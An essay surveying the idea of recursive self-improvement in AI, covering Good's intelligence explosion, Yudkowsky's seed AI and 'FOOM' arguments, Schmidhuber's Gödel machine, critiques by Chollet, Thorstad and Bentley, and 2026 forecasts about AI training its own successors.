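# Precedents for recursive self-improvement in nature and computing, and how far machine learning can extend them

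## What recursive self-improvement means, and what would count as a precedent

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves what produces its successors, and the successors then do the same. In AI, the system is usually imagined as a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can also write software. The model edits the code that trains the next model, which is somewhat better at programming and edits that code again. AI could advance much faster than it would with human programmers alone if each version makes larger or quicker improvements than the one before, but the process stalls if each version finds less to improve.

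Pieces of recursive self-improvement already exist. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) still called it purely theoretical, with no working example. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes fragments of the loop as engineering practice, although nearly all the work it covers improves a system against a fixed outside standard. The complete loop remains a forecast, which is why precedents matter. If evolution or older software has gone through such a process, its course is evidence about how fast the process runs and where it stops. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) claimed that the full version has no analogue in nature or in any other known process.

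### Where the idea and its terms come from

The statistician Irving John Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

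The first step of the argument is fairly secure. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, provided there is room for improvement. An explosion also requires each new machine to be a better designer than the last, by enough to make the next step possible. Hall (2007) points out in *Self-Improving AI* that humans may be able, given enough time, to create an artificial intellect equal to their own, and that intellect could then do the same, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

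Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He expected such machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess. His idea therefore included machines that work differently, not only machines that learn more.

The term "seed AI" goes back at least to September 1998, when Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998) on a mailing list and included "The Art of Seed AIs" among its alternative titles. In a reply, *Re: seed AI* (1999), he claimed the term as his own invention and defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. He called the process "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and by 2002 he was using both that phrase and "recursive self-improvement". It is unclear whether anyone else used "recursive self-improvement" before him.

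### What can change in an AI system

An AI system has several layers, and the claim that an AI "improved itself" can refer to any of them.

- Output: the answer that a model gives. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it. The gain disappears when the task ends.
- Weights: the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. In a method called STaR, a model trains on data that it generated itself.
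- Scaffold: the prompts, tools and control code around a model whose weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program of this kind that rewrites its own code.
- Architecture and learning rule: the architecture is the fixed design of a network, meaning its parts and how they connect, and the learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes of the weights. A researcher who doubles the number of layers in a network changes its architecture. One who alters how far each weight moves at each step of training changes the learning rule.
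- Training code: the software that builds a model from data, including its architecture and learning rule. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which pairs a language model's proposals with automated scoring, has improved procedures in the infrastructure that AI development relies on.
- Hardware: the chips and memory on which everything else runs. Yampolskiy separates buying more memory, which makes almost any system perform better, from engineering a faster type of memory. He counts only the engineering as a possible part of recursive improvement.

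Learning, in the ordinary sense of machine learning, changes only the weights. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input x into an output y, which one can write as y = f(x; w). The form of the calculation, f, is the architecture, and w stands for the weights, often billions of numbers. During training, the training code compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss L. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers it:

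new w = old w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

Here η is a small number that sets the length of the step. Repeating the step many times can turn a network that produces noise into one that writes working programs. But the formula updates only w. The programmers chose the number of layers, the connections between them and the formula itself before training began, and an ordinary training run has no step that changes those choices. Nor could the design be adjusted the way weights are, because a network can't gain a thousandth of a layer, so there is no slope to follow from one design to the next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed too, even if millions of people use the model.

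Yudkowsky made a similar distinction within the human brain. The genes that wire up the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, carry a limited amount of complexity, and the hippocampus then encodes a lifetime of memories. In a 2002 exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel also described the brain as modifying itself while its low-level learning algorithms stay fixed.

Learning can lead to redesign indirectly, and the forecast depends on this route. A model that learns to program in training can then edit the training code, and the edited code can give the next model a different architecture or learning rule. The model that made the edit keeps its old design.

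### One gain, repeated gains, and a better improver

Suppose a model rewrites a slow routine, cutting the cost of training its successor by a tenth. That single gain may be worth a lot of money, but it gives no reason to expect further gains.

Suppose instead that the same automated search finds a new saving every month. The gains repeat and may add up to something large, but the search itself does not improve. Yampolskiy puts evolutionary algorithms in this category. These programs generate many candidate solutions and keep the best according to a fixed measure. They tend to find the easy improvements early, and after that the gains become rarer and smaller.

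The process becomes recursive when the savings go into the search itself, so that it finds improvements sooner or finds ones the old search would have missed. Yampolskiy calls this getting "better at getting better". Yudkowsky calls a process weakly self-improving when a roughly constant improver works on a growing body of material, and strongly self-improving when growth in the material also makes the improver more intelligent. Human culture is one of his examples of weak self-improvement. Knowledge grew faster and faster because existing knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while human brains stayed much the same. If he is right about culture, acceleration alone does not prove that the improver has got better.

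Improving the improver does not guarantee that the gains continue. The process may reach a fixed point, a state that another round of the same process leaves unchanged. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. If the compiler is applied to its own source code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gain would be zero. These numbers are hypothetical, but the first two gains would compound to about 24% (1.20 × 1.03), and the process would end not far above that.

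The compiler gets stuck because the faster version still applies the same optimisations as the slower one. Yudkowsky describes a system with a limited set of rigid routines, which applies them wherever it can and then has nothing left to apply. Hall's case of an intellect that can build only its equal is also a fixed point, but it involves no gain along the way. Successive versions can even get worse. Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed a critical size for automata, below which building new ones is degenerative and above which each can produce others more complex than itself.

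### Three conditions for a precedent

A precedent for recursive self-improvement, rather than for more familiar kinds of improvement, should meet three conditions. They are based largely on the distinctions above, although neither Yudkowsky nor Yampolskiy states them in this form.

1. The process changes the mechanism that makes the improvements, and not merely the things on which that mechanism works.
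2. Later rounds inherit the change.
3. Because of the change, later rounds improve more or faster than they otherwise would, and this happens over several rounds.

The words "than they otherwise would" require comparing the old improver with the new one on the same task, with the same resources. Suppose one version of a coding model cuts the cost of training by 8%, and the next version, starting from the improved code, cuts it by a further 5%. If the older version would have managed only 1% on that improved code, the improver has become better even though the savings shrank, because the remaining problem has become harder. Conversely, a new version may find more savings only because its owners gave it ten times as many computers, with no contribution from any earlier change to the improver.

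A precedent must also show several rounds of self-improvement, because a system can improve itself for two rounds and then stop. Yudkowsky observed that an AI that has improved itself may be able to go back and improve a component a second time, but that this second gain need not make a further round possible.

The conditions are otherwise deliberately modest. Yampolskiy reports the theory that a truly recursive system would escape diminishing returns and make ever larger improvements. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor. No finite historical record could establish unlimited growth, so requiring it would exclude every precedent in advance. A process that improved its own improver for five rounds and then plateaued would be highly informative, including about why it plateaued.

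Rounds of self-improvement can be compared only if some standard of "better" stays the same from one to the next. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better" as one of its tasks. After a few generations, the AIs could be very different from their ancestors, and an observer would need a standard from outside the process to call them improvements.

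Learning the piano is clearly not recursive self-improvement. After a year of practice, a pianist plays far better, but the processes in her brain that turn repetition into skill work much as they did before. She may also have learned how to practise, for example by slowing down and taking the difficult bars separately. Even if that counts as a change in the mechanism of improvement, and she carries it into the following year, the gains are not recursive, because good practice habits speed up her progress at the piano without leading to better and better ways of practising. Her pupils can adopt her advice, but they still have to learn with the brains they were born with.

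### What "self" refers to

The piano player remains one person throughout, but it is harder to say what counts as the same AI system. Yampolskiy notes that recursive improvement might replace most of a program's source code from one generation to the next, which raises the question of what the "self" is if it is not the code. He avoids the problem by speaking of recursive source-code improvement, in which a system creates a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

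Whether a process counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on what "self" means. Suppose a laboratory's staff use a model to write the training code for its successor. If "self" means the individual model, it has not improved itself, because its weights haven't changed. If "self" means the line of models, the process might count, since the successor may inherit better training code and may in turn write better code for the next model. But someone would have to separate the model's contribution from the staff's. If "self" means the laboratory, including its staff and machines, the conditions are much easier to meet.

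Writers disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy calls the work of mixed human and AI teams indirect recursive improvement, and says it is not really self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves remain unenhanced. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows the process to run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, so long as the improvements of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. The AI company Anthropic has a narrower definition, which the Harvard Gazette quotes as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic reports that models write most of the code in its own laboratory while people choose the research questions. That arrangement could meet the Sienickis' definition but would not meet Anthropic's.

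The same holds for older cases, such as a chipmaker that designs new processors on computers built from its previous ones. The company as a whole might qualify as recursively self-improving, but we still couldn't tell from its record how far the computers could have got without the engineers.

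## The case that AI could repeatedly redesign itself

People who expect AI to redesign itself repeatedly do not usually claim that anything has done so before. Yudkowsky, a leading proponent, argued in blog posts in late 2008 that evolution and human thinkers both made their improvements through a mechanism that they hardly changed. In his view, an AI able to rewrite its own thinking would be the first to redesign the mechanism behind its own improvements. He wrote the posts during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the two later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

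### Yudkowsky's argument from recursion

A programmer writing a chess program draws on what she knows about chess and about solving programming problems in general. Her brain applies this knowledge with neural circuitry that natural selection produced and that she cannot edit. An advanced AI could write the program in much the same way, except that human programmers would have produced its "circuitry".

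Suppose someone asks the AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is another programming task, but the AI has a memory method of its own. If the new method is better, the AI can install it in itself and use it in all its later work, including the next redesign. Humans have never been able to do this. In Yudkowsky's view, not even farming or science rewrote anyone's neural circuitry.

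Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total paid out rises in a straight line, from $10 to $20 to $30. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the total grows exponentially. The rate of growth is constant in the first case (dy/dt = c) and proportional to what has already accumulated in the second (dy/dt = ky). Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he did not expect the future to continue past trends, which came from processes without this feedback. He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

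Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that natural selection improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that human brains then produced knowledge and technology at an exponential or slightly faster pace. He expected that an AI whose output also improves the AI itself would either level off almost at once or take off, which he called "FOOM", and become far more capable than anything else in existence within weeks or hours.

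A simple model shows why there might be little middle ground between self-improvement that stalls and self-improvement that accelerates. Suppose the first round of improvement is worth 10 points, and each round makes possible another worth k times as much. If k is 0.5, the total never exceeds 20 points, and if k is 0.9, it never exceeds 100. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than 1,000 points. Progress at a steady, human-like pace requires k to stay very close to 1 in every round. A summary of Yudkowsky's post, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the likelihood of human-scale progress "unbelievably low". Yudkowsky himself was slightly more careful and allowed for small loopholes, such as the possibility that deliberate design runs into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

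He did not expect every self-modifying program to improve at an accelerating rate. His counterexamples were optimizing compilers and EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own rules of thumb. He thought an immature AI would also stall if it had to improve itself unaided, so its programmers would need to keep working on it until its own improvements were large enough to lead to more.

The claim that a self-rewriting AI would be something new is more convincing than the claim that its progress must be either flat or explosive. The simple model keeps k constant, but a real AI might find many easy improvements and then run out, so that k starts above 1 and falls below it, producing a burst of progress followed by a plateau. When a commenter suggested that negative feedback might slow the process, Yudkowsky replied that the things that slow human economies, such as bureaucracy, come from people's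 stupidity and conflicting incentives, which an AI wouldn't share. That is a reasonable answer for bureaucracy, but not for delays with other causes, such as the time it takes to run an experiment.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the problem as a question about returns on investment, where the investment is "cognitive reinvestment", or using intelligence to get more or better intelligence. An AI could try to obtain more computers, run faster, or find better algorithms for its own thinking. The return is the problem-solving ability it gains. If a month of this work makes the AI 5% more capable, the next question is how much the improved version would gain from another month. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who says the key assumption is the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in the designer's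 intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky illustrates returns with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom released neutrons that could split other atoms, and k was the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team brought k to 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Had the reaction reached the same k without the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on the time between generations of neutrons as well as on k.

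Yudkowsky says he does not mean that AI should behave like uranium. He uses k as a metaphor to separate three scenarios.

- Fizzle (k below 1): an AI gets only logarithmic returns on its work. If a million units of work return six units (the base-10 logarithm of a million), reinvesting those six raises the return to about 6.000003, and further rounds add practically nothing.
- Combustion (k slightly above 1): AI gradually speeds up the world economy, which has reinvested its own output at a roughly exponential rate for decades. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
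- Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays): an AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. By the time it has used up these quick gains, it is capable enough to invent much better manufacturing technology.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion but presents the size of the returns as an open problem. He was less cautious in 2008, when he thought history had almost ruled out a gradual course.

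### Measured returns instead of a precedent

If Yudkowsky is right that the loop is new, no historical case can be an exact precedent for it. He relies instead on measurements of the returns on different kinds of investment in intelligence, not all of which favour his conclusion. In chess, multiplying a fixed program's computing power by a given factor adds only a constant amount to its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Better algorithms have raised ratings much more. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky also observes that the evolution of human ancestors did not take longer and longer to produce each advance in intelligence. But he suspects that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment has produced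 a roughly constant amount of progress each year.

He therefore rejects picking one historical curve and declaring that AI will follow it. Each curve describes a different kind of investment, and all of them are true at once. He wants a model of the underlying causes that fits all of these facts and could be applied to a case that has never occurred.

Yudkowsky's example is computer speed. Suppose that human researchers double it every 18 months, and that they then run on the computers they design. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months, then four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to 36 months, so speed would become infinite after three years. Yudkowsky concludes only that faster researchers would produce faster progress. He does not believe the three-year figure, which physical limits rule out. But minds that thought a million times faster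 than humans would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he finds it absurd that they would still need 18 months to double the speed of their computers.

A critic could reply that only the historical trend has been measured, and that nobody has observed the "difficulty" of designing chips. Yudkowsky relates this reply to the "outside view", which means forecasting from similar past cases. For instance, people predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year. He counters with the Lucas critique from economics, which holds that a past regularity can break down when the process behind it changes.

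The Lucas critique seems to apply here. The historical trend depended on human researchers, who think at a roughly constant speed, so there is little reason to expect it to hold if that speed changed greatly. How far progress would depart from the trend is much less certain. It depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder and on how much of the work involves physical experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up in proportion. In terms of the three conditions, Yudkowsky gives good reasons to think that changing the improver would matter a great deal, but he can't show from these measurements that the gains would continue for several rounds.

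### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that would improve itself, which Yudkowsky does not do. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, named his design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine changes its own code only when it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

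1. Programmers load a computer with an ordinary problem-solving program, which can be any conventional learning algorithm, and with a second program that searches for proofs.
2. They also supply axioms, which are formal statements that the machine treats as true. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the state of the hardware, what the computation costs, how the environment may respond, and what the initial software contains. They also define the utility function, the quantity that the machine is supposed to maximise. Typically, this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its lifetime.
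3. While the problem solver works, the proof searcher runs many small programs that generate proofs. It is looking for a pair: a rewrite of the machine's software, and a proof that the rewrite is useful.
4. When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. Until then, the code stays as it is.

The proof must establish the following inequality:

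expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of keeping the present code and continuing to search

The machine can compare the two sides without calculating their exact utilities. If it finds a way to double the speed of one routine in its proof searcher, for example, it may be easy to prove that the benefit over a long lifetime outweighs the few moments needed to install the change.

In Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, the right-hand side of the inequality is the expected utility of continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now has higher expected utility therefore also proves that waiting for an alternative would be worse. If the machine's axioms are consistent and allow it to foresee the consequences, it cannot get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one. It also doesn't need a separate program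 to supervise the rewriting, because the proof already accounts for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites.

This guarantee is narrower than the word "optimal" suggests. It applies to any rewrite the machine makes, but it does not ensure that the machine will make one. "Optimal" is also relative to the axioms and the utility function that the programmers chose. Schmidhuber points out that in an environment where the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would count as an improvement under its utility function, but the machine could no longer improve itself.

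The time needed to find proofs is a severe practical problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-generating programs, giving shorter programs a larger share. He proves that it needs at most a constant multiple of the time the best such program would need alone. The multiple does not grow as the tasks get harder, but it can be enormous. In a programming language with ten instructions, a 20-instruction program would get 1/10^20 of the time. If that program could find the proof in one second, the searcher might need around 10^20 seconds, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

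Schmidhuber replies that a Gödel machine, unlike earlier designs with a fixed proof searcher, can rewrite its searcher and so reduce this delay. But the original, slow searcher must first find the proof that justifies the rewrite. Programmers could help by supplying useful theorems in advance, and he ends his paper by asking which ones they should choose.

Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to ignore a rewrite if its benefit is one of them. It also has to ignore any rewrite whose proof it can't find with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, since he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. That seems too strong, because engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in tests. Schmidhuber's own earlier "success-story algorithm" similarly kept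 the self-modifications that had been followed by faster gains in reward and undid the rest.

No full implementation of a Gödel machine exists. Schlak (2026) explains in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for Der Spiegel, that the proofs are very hard to construct in practice. Yudkowsky agreed in 2008 that the design was genuinely recursive, but he thought the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to believe. Serious Science's lecture *Gödel Machine* presents the design as a formal version, "in a certain sense", of Good's remarks on the intelligence explosion. The design formalises the idea of a machine that improves itself, but the theorem does not cover the explosion, because it sets no minimum for the size, number or speed of the improvements.

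### What proponents claim in 2026

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues from recent progress in AI engineering. In his newsletter, *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) claims that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety". He says it is unclear how much of AI research it can automate, and he does not think that AI can yet invent radically new ideas.

He argues that an AI may not need original ideas to improve its successors. In his account, researchers mostly take a system that works, make some part of it larger, see what breaks, and fix it. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come only occasionally. An AI that could do only the routine work might therefore still make progress, though more slowly than one with original ideas.

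Clark also predicts future abilities. He gives a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor with no human involvement, and about 30% for 2027. He does not expect it in 2026, but thinks a smaller model might manage it within a year or two. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he adds that the trend may accelerate further. He says that if no such model exists by the end of 2028, this will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods. The forecast can therefore be tested, which is a strength. But a model that trains one successor has completed only one round, and Clark's percentages do not cover how many more would follow or how large their gains would be.

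His company, Anthropic, makes a weaker claim in *When AI builds itself*. It says that recursive self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Schlak that there is a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. He also says that solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refinement. That claim is difficult to check until someone has refined the solutions and made them work together. He compares self-improving AI today with AI image generation a decade ago, when the pictures were still poor. Clune has a financial interest in the outcome, as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI.

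Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, was less optimistic when he spoke to Schlak. He says people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. If a system can't tell whether its latest change was an improvement, the process may stop after one round. A Gödel machine would avoid this problem by requiring a proof that each change is an improvement, but current systems have no such proofs.

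Schmidhuber, now at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, makes the most far-reaching prediction. He told Schlak that the only limits on self-improvement are the speed of light and the available computing power. He expects the biggest leap to come when AI can act in the physical world as well as people do. Robots that can operate every machine and tool could then build more robots and improve their own hardware in the process. This prediction depends on robots with abilities that no existing robot has.

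## The case that self-improvement levels off or stays gradual

Two groups of critics reject the idea of a single AI racing ahead by improving itself. One expects self-improvement to run into obstacles and level off. The other expects the gains to continue and even compound, but through the combined work of a whole economy or laboratory, so no single system leaves the rest behind.

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, argued that self-improvement levels off. He later changed "impossibility" in the title to "implausibility". Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

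### Is intelligence tied to its situation?

Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He sees human intelligence as specialized for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus, and doubts that a human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body on the sea floor. He adds that children who grow up outside human culture never acquire normal human abilities. If intelligence depends this heavily on a body, an environment and an upbringing, improving the brain alone will not raise it very far, just as speeding up the conveyor belt alone does not make a factory produce more.

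He also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has no bearing on AI. Most of the "possible problems" come from worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to land heads again. We don't live in such a world. His example is a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias, named after the mathematician Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives

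chance of heads on the next toss = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next flip is heads. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. The rule contains no information about any particular coin, yet it soon predicts well for almost any bias, and it loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because she would notice if heads and tails alternated. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and the theorem does not imply that humans are near the top in generality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial, although he found "some valuable critiques" elsewhere in Chollet's essay.

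Yudkowsky's main example on upbringing is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. Human masters learn from a vast store of recorded games and from stronger players. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no reason why a more general system could not overtake people at reasoning or scientific investigation in a similar way. Some experience is always necessary, but that doesn't mean a large amount is.

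Yudkowsky clearly wins the argument about the theorem. AlphaGo Zero supports his case less, because Go is unusually convenient to learn. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games against itself, and every game has a definite winner. To improve AI research, an AI has to train models and test whether they are any better, which takes time and expensive computers. Chollet is therefore partly right that the situation matters, since the speed of improvement depends on how quickly a system can test its ideas. AlphaGo Zero also did not redesign itself. DeepMind's researchers chose its architecture and learning rule, and Yudkowsky himself says that it involved nothing he would call a seed AI.

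### What no human mind has done

None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet concludes that if superhuman AI comes, it will be the product of civilisation as a whole, including its books, computers and accumulated science. Such an AI would be no more able than one of us to build a better AI by itself. He makes the related point that exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional power over the world.

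Yudkowsky replies that people are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, so we can infer little from the differences between humans about what a very different mind could do. Anyone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would not have guessed that a related species would walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky also questions the idea that a single system cannot get much further with a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go programs have done so. He adds that even a human once did it, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky thinks this shows how inefficiently human brains combine when they can communicate only through speech and writing.

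The reply defeats Chollet's inference. An AI capable of AI research would start with all of civilisation's published papers and software, so it would be in a much better position than a solitary human brain. But the chess and Go programs, which people designed, surpassed people at playing games, and nothing has yet surpassed civilisation at designing systems that can themselves design. Chollet is right about the historical record, and Yudkowsky, who regards recursive self-improvement as unprecedented, has no reason to dispute it. They disagree about whether the absence of a precedent counts against the forecast.

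### Bottlenecks

In an interview (AI Podcast Clips, *François Chollet*), Chollet calls recursive improvement "absolutely a real thing", but says it does not usually lead to an explosion because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He imagines a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates. In theory its speed grows without limit, but in air, friction limits its speed, and if the air is removed, another limit takes over. He expects the same inside a mind, where smarter components would be harder to coordinate.

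Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents notice bottlenecks and work around them, which is why the world economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. He was particularly surprised by Chollet's claim that human brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, Yudkowsky guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If only their computers became 1,000 times faster, he would expect progress to speed up by a factor of five at most.

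These numbers are only guesses, but they are useful because they are so generous to Chollet. Yudkowsky assumes that bottlenecks absorb 95% of the increase in thinking speed, and he still gets fifty years of progress in one year. To support his conclusion, Chollet would therefore have to show that bottlenecks cancel almost the entire gain, and he doesn't estimate their size. This part of the exchange favours Yudkowsky, although a real bottleneck could be much tighter than he supposes.

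### Science as a system that improves itself

Chollet argues that science is already a self-improving system, since it produced computers and the internet, and both made scientists more productive. If this kind of feedback caused explosive progress, science should already show it. Instead, Chollet says, science consumes exponentially growing resources and produces roughly linear progress. He warns against measuring progress by counting papers or patents, which mostly reflect how many people are doing research. He prefers work by the researcher Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The ratings showed no upward trend in physics, biology or medicine.

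He gives several reasons why progress gets harder. The first people in a field make the easy discoveries, and their successors have much more to learn before they can contribute. As the number of researchers grows, they spend more of their time keeping up with each other. The cheap experiments have been done, so the next ones need more expensive equipment.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he again blames bureaucracy. He adds that every new scientist has to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas a computer could copy knowledge from another computer. He more firmly rejects Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, because he thinks any graph of world economic output refutes it.

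Yudkowsky also objects to how loosely Chollet uses the term "recursive self-improvement". Chollet's other examples include empires that conquer more territory with the armies their existing territory supports, and investors who earn more money because they have more to invest. By that standard, Yudkowsky says, a nuclear bomb is self-improving too. The objection is fair, because a richer investor earns more even if her way of choosing investments has not changed, so her case fails the first of the three conditions. Science comes closer to meeting them, since scientists have changed their instruments and methods, and later scientists have inherited the changes.

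Chollet has the stronger argument on science. Yudkowsky's graph of economic output shows that feedback can produce exponential growth, but growth of a few percent a year is far from an explosion. The history of science shows that a system can keep improving its own tools for a century without any obvious acceleration. But experts who compare discoveries may have no good way to express that one era's discoveries were ten times as important as another's, so their ratings could look flat even if progress had sped up.

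Chollet's own explanation of the flat trend also makes it less relevant to AI. He suggests that scientists expect linear progress and adjust their effort to match, and that if they do less, easy discoveries accumulate until someone makes them. If so, the steady pace reflects how much effort society chooses to make, and a system that suddenly put in much more effort might progress faster.

In the same interview, Chollet described his view as an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof". He has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, to look for an alternative to ever larger language models. According to a Summify summary of one of his interviews, Ndea gives priority to recursive self-improvement and wants to remove humans from continuous improvement. He may still hold his earlier view, because he never denied that a system could improve itself, and he could build one while expecting its progress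 to be steady.

### Thorstad and the burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether anyone has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. He criticises the hypothesis that self-improving artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, causing a break in human history after which our fate will depend largely on how we interact with them. He notes that a sizeable minority of AI researchers endorse it, along with philosophers such as David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

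Thorstad emphasises how strong this claim is. It requires growth to be fast and to stay fast until machines are many times more intelligent than people. One round of improvement would not be enough, nor would several small ones. Such a claim needs strong evidence, and he thinks the general evidence points the other way. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, as in computer chips, where steady progress has required a rapidly growing research effort. And if AI research needs several ingredients, improving one quickly does little good once another is in short supply.

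He then argues that the best-known defences of the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. A modest difference in ability apparently made a huge difference to the result. But Turing was working at the beginning of computer science, when one brilliant person could achieve a great deal. We cannot infer from this example how much the same advantage would achieve after a hundred rounds of improvement, when the remaining ideas are much harder.

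Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the AI does more and more of this work while recalcitrance stays low, progress accelerates. Bostrom gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Researchers might be missing a single insight, or the AI might become much more capable by reading everything on the internet. Either could plausibly cause a sudden jump, but each is a one-time gain, and the hypothesis requires growth that continues after such gains are used up.

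Thorstad's argument is more careful than Chollet's but establishes less. It shows that confidence in an explosion requires evidence about later rounds, which its defenders have not supplied. It does not show that an explosion is impossible, nor does he need it to. His criticism also does little to rule out a process that meets all three conditions and then plateaus.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that an isolated AI could get even that far. In *The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 essay for the European Parliament, he argues that intelligence grows only in response to challenges, so even an AI that could modify itself would need a constant supply of new and harder problems to become more intelligent. He also expects testing to become more demanding as systems become more complex, since a designer has to check that each change works.

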